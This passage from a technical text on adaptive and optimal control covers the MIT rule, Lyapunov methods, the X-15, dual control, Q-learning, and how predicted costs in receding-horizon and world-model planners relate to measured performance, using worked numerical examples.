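This method uses the measured cost directly to drive adaptation and minimises no other error. But the designer must still choose the size of the oscillation. A larger oscillation is easier to distinguish from noise but increases the measured cost, and the method has no rule for balancing these effects.

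### The MIT rule

If a designer knows roughly how a setting affects the output, the controller can calculate the slope instead of finding it by experiment. Whitaker, Yamron and Kezer took this approach at MIT in 1958 for high-performance aircraft, whose response changes so much with speed and altitude that a fixed autopilot suits only part of the flight. In their method, *model-reference adaptive control*, a reference model calculates how the aircraft should respond to a command, and the error e is the actual output minus the model's output. This makes adaptation a tracking problem, in which the error has a direction as well as a size.

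Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give the *MIT rule* as

dθ/dt = −k e (∂e/∂θ),

where θ is an adjustable setting of the controller and k determines how fast it changes. The product e(∂e/∂θ) is the slope of e²/2, so the rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error.

Suppose a plant doubles its input, but the designer wants the output to equal the command. The controller multiplies the command by θ, so the right value is 0.5. For a command of 1 the output is 2θ, the error is 2θ − 1 and ∂e/∂θ is 2. In steps of size k, the rule becomes

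next θ = θ − 2k(2θ − 1).

With k = 0.1 and a start at θ = 0, it gives these values:

| Step | θ | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.784 | −0.216 |

Each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1 − 4k, which is 0.6 here. At k = 0.5 the factor is −1, and θ alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The rule diverges when k is above 0.5. With k = 0.6, θ goes 0, 1.2, −0.48, 1.87 and so on.

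The safe step size also depends on the command. A command of r makes both the error and its slope r times as large, so the factor becomes 1 − 4kr². With k = 0.1, the rule converges for commands of 1 and 2 but diverges for a command of 3. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule can also become unstable when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. In the example, if each adjustment uses the error from four steps earlier, the rule diverges with a step size of 0.1 even for a command of 1.

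### Lyapunov's method

The slope of the squared error shows which way to adjust the controller at a given moment, but a controller that keeps following the slope may never settle. From the mid-1960s, engineers including Parks, Butchart and Shackcloth derived adjustment rules from the stability theory of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer finds a quantity that is zero only when all the errors are zero, and chooses the rule so that this quantity can never rise.

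Suppose the plant in the example responds with a lag, so that its output y changes at the rate −y + 2θr, where r is the command. The reference model has the same lag with θ fixed at 0.5. Subtracting one from the other gives

de/dt = −e + 2(θ − 0.5)r.

A suitable quantity is

V = e² + (2/k)(θ − 0.5)².

If the controller uses the rule dθ/dt = −k e r, the terms that contain both e and θ cancel, and V changes at the rate −2e². V can therefore never rise, however large k is, so the error and the setting both stay bounded. The rule doesn't use the right setting, 0.5, which appears only in the proof. It closely resembles the MIT rule, but uses the command r where the MIT rule uses ∂e/∂θ, which lags behind the command.

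No one would use V to score the system, because it includes the distance between θ and its ideal value, and a pilot cares only about e. But e² alone can rise for a while as the setting of θ improves, so proving stability required a different criterion from the one that measured performance. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule in effect uses only part of a Lyapunov function, because its cost contains only the performance error.

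The proof also doesn't guarantee that the controller learns the right value of θ. V stops falling whenever e is zero, even if θ is wrong. When the command is zero, for example, every value of θ gives the same output, so the error gives the controller no information about θ.

### The X-15 and Rohrs's analysis

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that first flew in 1959. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA account, only one of them, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller. The designers of this controller, the MH-96, wanted the highest feedback gain that didn't make the aircraft oscillate. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet (about 70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound. It broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

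Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the circumstances of the crash in a simulation that combined a full nonlinear model of the aircraft with a detailed model of the MH-96. They then used later stability theory to design a replacement controller. Their simulation is good evidence that the MH-96 could contribute to such an accident, but a single crash is weak evidence against adaptation in general. Åström and Kumar give the crash as one reason interest in adaptive flight control declined in the late 1960s. Another was the success of *gain scheduling*, in which the controller measures the flight conditions and changes its settings to suit them. This method adapts to conditions the designer has foreseen, without using a performance measure in flight.

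The Lyapunov rules also had a weakness, because their proofs assumed that the model had the right form and that nothing disturbed the system. Egardt showed in 1979 that even small disturbances could make adaptive controllers unstable. In the 1980s Rohrs and colleagues examined *unmodelled dynamics*, which are behaviours the designer has left out of the model, such as a fast vibration or a lag in a motor. Annaswamy and Fradkov's summary of the work of this period is that neither gradient nor Lyapunov rules were enough to keep a system stable under such conditions.

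The running example shows how this can happen. Let the policy be u = −θx, and let the controller add 0.01x² to θ after every step, a rule that Lyapunov's method supports for the continuous version of the system. From x = 1 and θ = 0, without disturbances, the error shrinks towards zero and θ settles at about 0.1. If a random disturbance with variance 1 is added at every step, the average squared error can't fall below 1, so θ rises by at least 0.01 per step on average and passes 2 within about 200 steps. Each correction is then more than twice as large as the error, and the system's swings keep growing. In the continuous version a high gain is harmless in theory, but an unmodelled lag in the motor can make it just as dangerous.

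The rule fails because it raises θ in response to any error, including errors that no value of θ could remove. Later designers kept θ within fixed bounds, scaled the signals or made sure the commands varied enough to reveal the right setting. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the modified rules to regularisation in machine learning, which adds a penalty, typically for large parameter values, to the training error.

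### The self-tuning regulator

Factory engineers wanted adaptive controllers for a different reason. Experiments to measure how a plant responds take a long time and require skilled staff, so the engineers looked for a controller that could measure that response during normal operation. The *self-tuning regulator*, which Åström and Wittenmark analysed in 1973, repeatedly fits a model to recent data and derives a policy from the model.

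Suppose the next state is x + bu plus noise, and b is unknown. The regulator chooses the estimate of b that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. If an action of −1 changed the state by −2.3 and an action of −2 changed it by −3.6, the estimate is

(1 × 2.3 + 2 × 3.6) / (1² + 2²) = 1.9.

The regulator then acts as if this estimate were exact. To minimise the expected square of the next state, it applies u = −x/1.9, which is −2 at x = 3.8.

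The regulator uses prediction error to fit the model and the variance of the output to choose the action. A model can fit the data perfectly and still lead to the wrong action. Suppose the next state is ax + bu, where a and b are both 1 but the regulator has to estimate them, and the policy so far has been u = −x/2. The state has therefore halved at every step. A model with a = 1.5 and b = 2 also predicts this perfectly, but it leads to the policy u = −0.75x, while the true model leads to u = −x. More data from the old policy can't distinguish the two models. The regulator has to act differently to find out which is right, and neither criterion gives it a reason to do so.

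In practice, disturbances and changes of target often provide enough variation. Fitting a full model of a process and its noise is a hard nonlinear problem, but Åström and Wittenmark found that a regulator based on ordinary least squares could still converge to the desired controller. Åström and Kumar report that proofs of stability and convergence took several more years. Meanwhile, engineers used self-tuning regulators to steer ships, hold very tight tolerances in rolling mills, and control chemical reactors and ore crushers. Some adaptive systems have run for more than 30 years.

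### Dual control

Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action in an unknown system both moves the state and produces information that can improve later actions. He called the problem of balancing these two effects *dual control*. The best controller has to probe the system to learn about it, but also act cautiously while the system is still poorly understood. The small correction of −x/3 for a motor of uncertain strength was an example of this caution.

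The backwards motor illustrates probing. The next state is x + bu, where b is fixed at either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cost is still x² + u² and there is no noise. The average value of b is zero, so an agent that relies on certainty equivalence acts as if u had no effect. It applies u = 0 and learns nothing, so its estimate stays at zero. Starting from x = 1, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

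Suppose the agent instead applies a small probe ε. The first step costs 1 + ε², and the next state is 1 + ε or 1 − ε, which reveals b. From then on the agent can use the optimal policy with the right sign, at a cost of 1.618 times the square of the state. The expected total is

1 + ε² + 1.618 × ½[(1 + ε)² + (1 − ε)²] = 2.618(1 + ε²).

A small enough probe therefore brings the expected cost as close to 2.618 as desired, compared with 1.618 for an agent that knows the sign from the start. The difference of 1 is the cost of spending one step on the experiment. The agent needs no curiosity bonus, because minimising the expected total cost already requires it to experiment. There is no optimal probe, because a smaller one is always better but a probe of zero reveals nothing.

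Noise removes this oddity. If a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 also affects the next state, a probe of 0.1 lets the agent guess the sign correctly only 54 per cent of the time. A probe of 1 raises this to 84 per cent and a probe of 2 to 98 per cent, but larger probes cost more. *Dual control of a first‐order system with two possible gains* (Bernhardsson, 1989) computes the dual control law for a noisy system of this kind.

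The mathematics is Bellman's equation with a larger state. Bellman treated the agent's probabilities for the unknown quantities as part of the state, and the combination is called the *hyperstate*. In the example, it consists of x and the probability p that b is +1:

V(x, p) = min over u of [x² + u² + ⟨V(x + bu, p′)⟩].

Here p′ is the probability after the agent sees the result, and the angle brackets denote the expected value. The possible improvement from p to p′ makes an experiment worthwhile.

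The larger state brings back the curse of dimensionality. If an agent has five unknown coefficients and describes its beliefs about them by a normal distribution, it needs five means and 15 variances and covariances, which adds 20 variables to the state. Åström and Kumar say this is why engineers turned to self-tuning regulators. Others looked for approximations. In *Simulations of Two Suboptimal Dual Controllers*, Pernebo and Sternby (1978) tried two on a system whose unknown gain varied over time and found that they performed much the same, although their calculations were completely different.

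A few dual control problems, such as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, have simple solutions. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown. A doctor who tests several new drugs faces a similar choice. Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that, for discounted rewards, the gambler can solve the problem by calculating a separate index for each machine and always playing the machine with the highest index. The index is the largest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted playing time that the gambler can achieve on that machine by choosing when to stop.

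For example, suppose a new machine is equally likely to pay €1 on every play or never to pay, and the discount factor is 0.9. The gambler plays once, then stops if it pays nothing and continues forever if it pays. The expected discounted reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the expected discounted playing time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the index is about 0.91. The gambler should therefore try this machine before one that is certain to pay €0.90 each time. The index is about €0.41 higher than the new machine's average payment of €0.50 because the gambler can use the result of the first play to decide whether to continue.

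### Temporal-difference learning

Dual control uses the hyperstate to plan how the agent will learn. A less demanding approach is to learn the cost-to-go from experience. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed a method in which the agent compares each prediction with the next one. This is faster than waiting until the end of each attempt to compare the prediction with the total cost.

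In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts the chance of rain on Saturday every day. The forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. A temporal-difference method then raises the prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. In 1959, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had used the same idea in a draughts program that moved its evaluation of each position closer to its evaluation of the next.

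A prediction can be a better training signal than the actual result. Sutton describes a game in which a player reaches a new position, moves from there to a position known to lose 90 per cent of the time, and then happens to win. A method that learns only from results would rate the new position as winning. A temporal-difference method would rate it as bad because it led to a position with a poor estimate. This is an advantage only if that estimate is reasonably accurate, since any error in it would carry over to the new position.

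When an agent predicts cost, its prediction for the current state should equal the stage cost plus its prediction for the next state. Any difference is the *temporal-difference error*, which the agent reduces by changing its prediction. The cost function determines what the agent predicts, but the immediate aim of learning is to make the predictions consistent.

### Q-learning

A cost-to-go for each state isn't enough to choose an action without a model, because the agent also has to know where each action leads. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a number Q(x, u) for each combination of state and action. It estimates the total cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent applies

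Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + β[ℓ + γ min over v of Q(x′, v) − Q(x, u)],

where ℓ is the stage cost, x′ the next state, v any action available there, γ the discount factor and β the step size.

Suppose the agent in the running example can use only whole-number actions, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. At x = 2 it applies u = −1, incurs a cost of 4 + 1 = 5 and arrives at x = 1. Its old estimate for this action was 6, and its lowest estimate at x = 1 is 2. The observed cost and next state give a new total of 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8, so the agent moves its estimate halfway from 6 to 6.8, to 6.4. If it repeats the step often enough, the estimate approaches 6.8, the correct value. The agent never uses the formula x + u. If the motor were connected backwards, it would learn through the same update that u = +1 is the better action.

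Sutton and colleagues call Q-learning *direct* adaptive optimal control because it learns a policy without fitting a model of the system. An *indirect* method fits a model and solves Bellman's equation again whenever the model changes. This takes little computation for a linear system with squared costs, so the distinction hardly matters there. For a nonlinear system it can take a great deal of computation, while a Q-learning update needs only a few operations. The two approaches also combine well. In Sutton's *Dyna* design, the agent learns a model from its experience, uses it to generate imaginary steps, and applies the Q-learning update to these as well as to real steps.

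Watkins proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues call the second condition weak, since any method that solves the problem would have to meet it. They suggest that the agent usually take the action with the best estimated value and occasionally choose one at random.

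Q-learning uses the cost to learn which actions are good, but unlike dual control, its update has no term for the value of information. The designer, not the cost function, therefore determines how often the agent experiments. Suppose an agent with the backwards motor is at x = 1, where it takes a random action with probability 1/10 at each step and otherwise does nothing. It waits nine steps on average before its first experiment, at a cost of 9, while the dual controller experiments at once.

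### A relative-entropy criterion

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, replace expected cost with a different criterion for adaptation. Their designer already has a set of expert controllers, each made for one possible environment, but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. The adaptive agent should behave as much as possible like the right expert. Ortega and Braun measure the difference by *relative entropy*:

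D = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where p is the probability that the right expert gives to an action or observation and q is the adaptive agent's probability for it. D is the average number of extra bits that somebody would need to record the expert's behaviour with a code designed for the agent's.

Minimising the expected total of D leads to the *Bayesian control rule*. The agent keeps a probability for each environment and updates it after each observation. Before each action, it picks an environment at random according to these probabilities and does what the expert for that environment would do.

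The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. With the backwards motor, one expert applies −0.618x and the other +0.618x. If the agent picked the first expert by coin toss and then updated on having applied −0.618x, it would become certain that b is +1 before seeing any result. Ortega and Braun therefore treat actions as *interventions*, which change the world but carry no information about it until the agent sees their effects.

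From x = 1, the first action costs 1 + 0.382 whichever expert the agent picks. The total is 1.618 if the choice is right, but if it is wrong, the error grows to 1.618 before the agent corrects it, and the total is 5.618. The average is 3.618, which is much better than certainty equivalence. The rule does worse than a tiny probe because it only allows actions that one of the experts would take.

The table also includes a policy that reverses the sign of its correction at every step. *Minimax Dual Control*, which is about worst-case performance, mentions such a controller for a related system. In the running example, applying u = x and then u = −x brings the error to zero within two steps for either value of b.

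| Agent | Expected total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|
| knows the sign of b | 1.618 |
| dual control with a tiny probe | just above 2.618 |
| Bayesian control rule | 3.618 |
| alternating signs | 6 |
| certainty equivalence | unlimited |

Ortega and Braun also tested their rule on slot machines with ten levers, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays. In the long run it did about as well as the Gittins index, which was clearly better in the early plays but took several hours to compute in advance. A simpler method, which usually played the lever that had done best so far and occasionally chose at random, levelled off at choosing the best lever about 60 per cent of the time. These results are a good practical reason to use the Bayesian control rule as an approximation that needs little computation.

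But the Bayesian control rule can be extremely slow. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, the agent must take the same action k times in a row to get a reward, and doesn't know whether the right action is A or B. An agent that minimises expected cost would stick to one action long enough to test it, which takes about k steps. An agent using the Bayesian control rule chooses at random each time, because nothing it observes indicates which action is right, so it needs about 2^k steps, or roughly a million for k = 20. Ortega and Braun prove that their agent converges to the right expert under certain conditions, but this can take far too long to be useful.

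Relative entropy also doesn't remove the need for a cost function, because the designer typically uses one to create the experts. Relative entropy measures mistakes in bits, regardless of their consequences, so an unlikely action that wastes a cent counts the same as an equally unlikely one that wrecks the machine.

In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun derive control and estimation from a single formula. The formula is the expected utility of a new probability distribution minus α times its relative entropy from an initial one, where α converts information into units of utility. For control, the agent keeps the initial distribution fixed and chooses the new one. Suppose two actions have utilities of 0 and 1 and are equally likely at first. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time, and this share approaches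 100 per cent as α approaches zero.

For estimation, the agent keeps the final distribution fixed and looks for the initial distribution that fits it best. The expected utility is then the same whichever initial distribution the agent chooses, so only the relative entropy matters. The formula is elegant, but it doesn't make utility guide learning, because one term drives the choice of actions and another drives the fitting of beliefs.

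### When one total covers learning and control

*Adaptive Control Theory* points out that a controller may take so long to find a satisfactory policy that it is worthless, and concludes that designers must evaluate how well a controller adapts as well as the policy it ends up with. A total cost counted from the first step measures both. The dual controller is the clearest case of one criterion governing both learning and control. Of its total cost of 2.618, 1 comes from learning and 1.618 from control, and the agent minimises the sum.

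Whether and when an agent should experiment depends on how the designer totals the cost over time. The long-run average cost is zero for every agent in the table except the one that uses certainty equivalence. By that measure, an agent that waited a million steps before its first experiment would be as good as one that experimented immediately. Discounting, by contrast, can make learning not worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.5, the index of the new slot machine falls from 0.91 to 0.67, so a gambler who has a machine that is certain to pay €0.80 would never try the new one.

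The cost function also can't determine which possibilities the agent considers or their initial probabilities. If a designer builds a dual controller that assigns probability 1 to the motor being connected correctly, the controller will calculate no benefit from experimenting, and it will keep pushing the wrong way after the electrician's mistake.

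## How predicted cost relates to measured performance

Bryson's climb to 20 km was predicted to take 332 seconds and took 330 in the test flight that Åström and Kumar describe. Other accounts give a test time of 338 seconds, still within 2 per cent of the prediction. Bryson (1962), working with Walter Denham, started with a trial schedule for the aircraft's angle of attack, calculated how a small change at each moment would affect the outcome, changed the schedule slightly in the most useful direction and repeated the process. According to AIAA (2024), an American institute for aerospace engineers, the answer was surprising because it had the aircraft first dive through the speed of sound.

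The calculation covered the whole climb and minimised elapsed time, which was exactly what the stopwatch measured. The close agreement suggests that the model of the aircraft was accurate too. Many agents have none of these advantages. They plan a few steps ahead with a model learned from limited data, and from thousands of plans they choose the one with the lowest predicted cost.

### Short horizons

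In the running example, if the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system, any gap between predicted and measured cost comes from the horizon. From x = 1, a receding-horizon controller that plans two steps ahead plans to halve the error and then do nothing, at a cost of 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. But it never carries out the second step. At x = 0.5 it plans again, halves the error again at a cost of 0.31, and continues this way for a total cost of 1.667. The prediction was too low because it left out the cost of the 0.5 error remaining at the end of the plan.

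| Horizon | Predicted cost | Measured cost | Excess over the optimum of 1.618 | Largest excess allowed by the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited | no bound |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.667 | 3% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.619 | 0.06% | 9% |
| 4 | 1.615 | 1.618 | 0.001% | 3% |

With a one-step horizon, the controller predicts a cost of 1 and does nothing. The prediction is correct for the step it covers, but the controller incurs the same cost at every later step.

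A terminal cost can reverse the gap, making the predicted cost higher than the incurred cost. With a terminal cost of 2x² and a horizon of one step, the controller predicts a cost of 1.667 and incurs 1.625. The prediction assumes that the controller will cancel the remaining error all at once, but its later actions incur less cost than that.

A prediction can also be too high because it leaves out the agent's ability to react. *Model Predictive Control for Markov Decision Processes* (Gros, 2023) distinguishes planning a fixed sequence of actions from optimising a policy. Suppose the running example starts at x = 0 and a random disturbance with variance 1 affects every step. The best fixed sequence for three steps is to do nothing, with an expected cost of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If the agent can observe the first disturbance and correct half of it, the expected cost is 2.5.

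### Bounds on the measured cost

In the table, the measured cost comes from running the controller forever, which is easy only because the example is so simple. Grüne and Rantzer (2007), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, show how to bound it from the predictions themselves. Let V(x) be the predicted cost from state x, and let x′ be the state after the controller's next action. Suppose there is a number α between 0 and 1 such that, in every state,

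V(x) − V(x′) ≥ α × stage cost.

The predicted cost then works like a budget, and every euro the agent spends uses up at least α euros of it. Adding the inequality over many steps makes the intermediate predictions cancel:

α × (total of the stage costs) ≥ 0 and ≤ V(first state) − V(last state).

The last prediction can't be negative, so the total measured cost is at most V(first state)/α, where V(first state) is the cost predicted at the first state.

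For the two-step controller, the predicted cost is 1.5x² and the next state is x/2, so the predicted cost falls by 1.5x² − 0.375x² = 1.125x² in one step. The stage cost is 1.25x². The ratio of the fall to the stage cost, α, is 0.9 in every state, so the measured cost from x = 1 is at most 1.5/0.9 = 1.667. The bound is exact because α is constant. With a one-step horizon, the predicted cost doesn't fall, so α is zero and there is no bound.

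An engineer can calculate this ratio while the controller runs. A ratio that stays near 0.9 is encouraging, but the guarantee holds only if the inequality is also true in states the system has not yet visited.

Grüne and Rantzer also give a bound that an engineer can use before running anything. Suppose the best two-step plan never costs more than 1 + g times the best one-step plan, and no plan with a horizon from 2 to N costs more than 1 + g times its own first stage cost. Then

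measured cost ≤ optimal cost × (1 + g)^(N−2) / [(1 + g)^(N−2) − g^N],

provided that the denominator is positive. In the running example g = 0.5, which gives the last column of the table. The bound has the right shape but is very cautious. For a horizon of three steps it allows an excess of 9 per cent, when the true excess is less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

The bound requires a longer horizon for systems that are slow to bring under control. If a plan's total cost can be 11 times the cost of its first step, g is 10 and the formula gives no guarantee until the horizon reaches 51 steps. A shorter horizon might also work, but the engineer would need another way to show it.

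With a suitable terminal cost, the inequality holds with α = 1, and the measured cost can't exceed the prediction. Grüne and Rantzer warn against taking reassurance from the fact that every receding-horizon controller is optimal for *some* cost function, since this doesn't indicate how well the controller performs under the original cost. The two-step controller, for example, is exactly optimal for the stage cost x² + u² − ½(x + u)², which subtracts half the square of the next error.

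An upper bound alone can't show that a controller is bad. do Nascimento, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with Multiple Constraint Horizons*, add a lower bound. If the prediction never falls by more than β times the stage cost, and it approaches zero as the system settles, the same addition gives

V/β ≤ measured cost ≤ V/α.

If the ratio of predicted to measured cost is between 0.8 and 0.95, a predicted cost of 100 means a measured cost between about 105 and 125. Without a terminal cost, the predicted cost was already a lower bound on the measured cost. The bound from do Nascimento and colleagues is, they believe, the first that can improve on it.

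The two bounds on cost apply to controllers that impose strict safety limits on the first part of each plan and looser limits on the rest. Checking fewer strict limits saves computation, and the bounds help the designer decide how many to check. If the lower bound for one design is above the upper bound for another, the designer can reject the first without running either.

### Wrong models

With the worn motor, each action of the policy u = −0.618x removes 31 per cent of the error instead of 62 per cent. Starting from x = 1, the policy's measured cost is 2.645, compared with a predicted cost of 1.618 and a cost of 2.562 for the best policy for this motor. The worn motor accounts for 0.94 of the 1.03 gap between prediction and measurement, and a better policy could have avoided only 0.08, so a large prediction error is poor evidence that an agent is acting badly.

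A policy can have a lower cost than predicted and still be well short of optimal. If the motor is twice as strong as the model assumes, the same policy has a cost of 1.464, which is less than the prediction. But the best policy for the strong motor has a cost of 1.207, so the agent's cost is 21 per cent higher than necessary. With the weak motor, it was only 3 per cent higher.

Small model errors usually affect measured performance less than they affect predicted cost, because small departures from the best policy barely raise the cost. If the motor is 10 per cent stronger than expected, the predicted cost is about 5 per cent too high, but the policy's measured cost is only 0.15 per cent above that of the best policy. Doubling the error to 20 per cent roughly quadruples this excess, to 0.6 per cent.

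Leaving something out of the model can do more harm than getting a number slightly wrong. Suppose a steady draught adds 1 to the state at every step. The policy u = −0.618x then settles at x = 1.618, where the correction offsets the draught, and the cost stays at 3.618 per step. The model, which omits the draught, predicts that the cost will shrink to zero. Åström and Kumar point out that linear-quadratic controllers don't remove such lasting errors automatically, and that the designer can fix this by adding a model of the disturbance. An agent that estimated the draught and corrected for it would hold the state at zero, at a cost of 1 per step.

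Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems*, combine model error and a short horizon in one bound. Their controller plans with an estimated linear model, has limits on its actions and doesn't update the model while it runs. If V is the lowest cost that a controller with perfect knowledge could achieve, then

measured cost ≤ [(1 + a)V + b] / (1 − m − h).

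The terms a, b and m measure the effect of model error and are zero if the model is perfect. h comes from the short horizon and shrinks as the horizon grows. The bound holds only if m + h is less than 1. For example, if a is 0.05, b is zero and m + h is 0.2, the measured cost is at most 31 per cent above the optimum.

Liu, Shi and De Schutter tested the bound on an unstable system with two state variables and actions no larger than 0.1. They generated 100 wrong models at random for each size of model error between 0.001 and 0.01. The bound rose as the error grew. A longer horizon also increased a, b and m, because a model's mistakes accumulate over the steps of a plan. A longer horizon can therefore weaken the guarantee when the model is poor, even though it always helps when the model is exact and the bound applies. The bound covers the worst case, so actual performance may not get worse.

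### Wrong estimates of the cost-to-go

An agent that has learned an estimate of the optimal cost-to-go can look just one step ahead. It picks the action with the lowest sum of the stage cost and the discount factor γ times the estimate for the next state. Suppose the model is right and every estimate is within ε of the correct value. A classical result for discounted problems limits the damage:

measured cost − optimal cost ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

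The estimate can be too high by γε for one action and too low by γε for another, so the agent may choose an action up to 2γε worse than the best. This loss can occur at every step, so the discounted total can reach 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the excess is at most 18, and it can come close to that. Suppose a pump costs 1.79 per step in its normal mode, and the agent can switch it at no cost to a second mode that costs nothing. The correct cost-to-go is zero in both modes, but the agent estimates −1 for the normal mode and +1 for the second. Staying in the normal mode appears to cost 1.79 − 0.9 = 0.89 and switching appears to cost 0.9, so the agent never switches. Its discounted cost is 17.9, although each estimate is off by only 1. If γ were 0.99, the bound would be 198.

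*Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control for Unconstrained and Constrained Linear Quadratic Problems and Beyond* (Li, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same proof for linear systems with squared costs. These problems have no discount factor, but a stabilising controller shrinks the state at every step, which limits later mistakes much as discounting does. In the running example, a terminal cost of 2x² overestimates the optimal cost-to-go by 0.38 at x = 1. With a one-step horizon, the classical bound on the excess cost is about 0.11.

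Li and colleagues then prove a tighter bound for terminal costs that don't rise when the designer applies Bellman's equation to them once. The terminal cost of 2x² qualifies, because one application gives 1.667x². For this cost, the tighter bound is 0.056 and the actual excess is 0.007. They also show that the excess is at most proportional to the square of the remaining error in the cost estimate. Halving the error in the terminal cost from 0.38 to 0.19 reduces the actual excess from 0.007 to 0.002. This helps explain why predictive controllers often work well with rough terminal costs.

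### Choosing the plan with the lowest prediction

Even an agent whose predictions are right on average will usually underestimate the cost of the plan it chooses. Suppose ten plans all have a true cost of 10, and the error in each prediction is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten predictions averages about 8.46, so an agent that chooses that plan underestimates its cost by 1.54 on average. The average underestimate is 0.56 with two plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Comparing more plans here lowers the predicted cost of the chosen plan without changing its true cost. An independent second prediction for the chosen plan would be right on average, because its error did not affect the choice.

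This *selection effect* can also lead to worse choices. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 10, which the agent predicts exactly. Nine others have a true cost of 11, and their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2. The agent chooses one of the nine worse plans about 96 per cent of the time. This happens even if the agent doesn't favour risk, because each of the nine unreliable predictions is another chance for a worse plan to look better than the best one.

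An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. If all the predicted costs are 5 too low, for example, the ranking stays the same. Errors that differ between plans can change the choice, and the size of the differences limits how much worse the chosen plan can be. If no prediction is more than 1 too high or 2 too low, the chosen plan costs at most 3 more than the best one available.

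### Search in learned world models

Robotics researchers increasingly plan with *world models*, neural networks that learn to predict how an agent's actions will change its observations. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. The planner predicts the latent state at the end of each plan, and the predicted cost is the squared distance between that state and the latent state of an image of the goal.

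Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested how far a planner can trust the predicted cost, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a fixed world model. The planner started with random plans and adjusted them with up to 90 steps of gradient descent on the predicted cost. At 720 points in the robot's journeys, the researchers reset the simulator to the same state and carried out the plans to measure the true error on the same scale as the prediction.

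The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps of adjustment, then changed little, measuring 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

A planner can lower the predicted cost by choosing a plan with a lower true cost or one whose cost the model underestimates more. If a small change to a plan lowers its true cost by 1 and makes the model underestimate that cost by 4 more, the predicted cost falls by 5. The slope of the predicted cost combines both effects, so a planner that follows it can't distinguish them.

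In a second experiment, Liu, Fang and colleagues compared plans from three sources in 300 states, with eight plans from each source. The sources were the gradient search, recordings of the robot in similar states, and a neural network trained on recorded movements that took account of the current goal.

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and true ranking | Model picks the best of eight | True error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
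|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| recordings | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| trained proposer | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

A planner needs both good candidate plans and a reliable way to compare them. The model's ranking of the searched plans was no better than picking at random, which would find the best plan 12.5 per cent of the time. The same model ranked the recorded plans fairly well, but those plans were not aimed at the current goal, and even a good choice among them led to a large error.

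To correct this, *CriticJEPA* has the trained network propose plans and uses the world model only to choose between them. Choosing from 100 proposals without any gradient steps gave a true error of 20.2 at the 720 test points, lower than the gradient search achieved at any stage. A second version takes a few gradient steps but penalizes moving far from the original proposal.

More search did not improve the success rate. In three runs on the same 50 maze tasks, the original planner solved 68, 80 and 68 per cent, an average of 72 per cent. Starting each low-level search with five times as many plans gave an average of 70 per cent. The original planner solved 92 per cent of the tasks in at least one of its three runs, so the world model was good enough for most of them, but the planner didn't find the successful plans reliably.

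These experiments separate predicted from true cost unusually well because a simulator can return to the same state for every plan. But they use only one model and one maze, so the gap between predicted and true cost may be very different elsewhere.

### Distance as a predicted cost

A planner can also fail when its predictions are accurate, if the distance to the goal in latent space is a poor measure of how much work remains. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studies a ball that has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. An image of the ball just across the wall from the goal looks much like the goal image, so the latent distance between them is small. Moving the ball towards the doorway can increase this distance. A planner with a short horizon may predict only the increase and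 leave the ball where it is.

They checked this without using the world model's predictions. They drew an image of the ball at every permitted position, encoded each image and measured its distance from the goal image. The distance was often a good guide near the goal but a poor one further away.

The repair leaves the encoder and the world model unchanged and adds a small trained network, called an adapter, that changes only how the planner measures distance. Training starts with the ball near the goal, where the original distance measure works well enough for the planner to succeed. In a successful attempt, later images are usually closer to completion than earlier ones, so the adapter learns to give them a lower cost. The planner then starts from further away, using the improved cost, and collects more examples. Some failed attempts also help, because the robot made partial progress before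 it failed.

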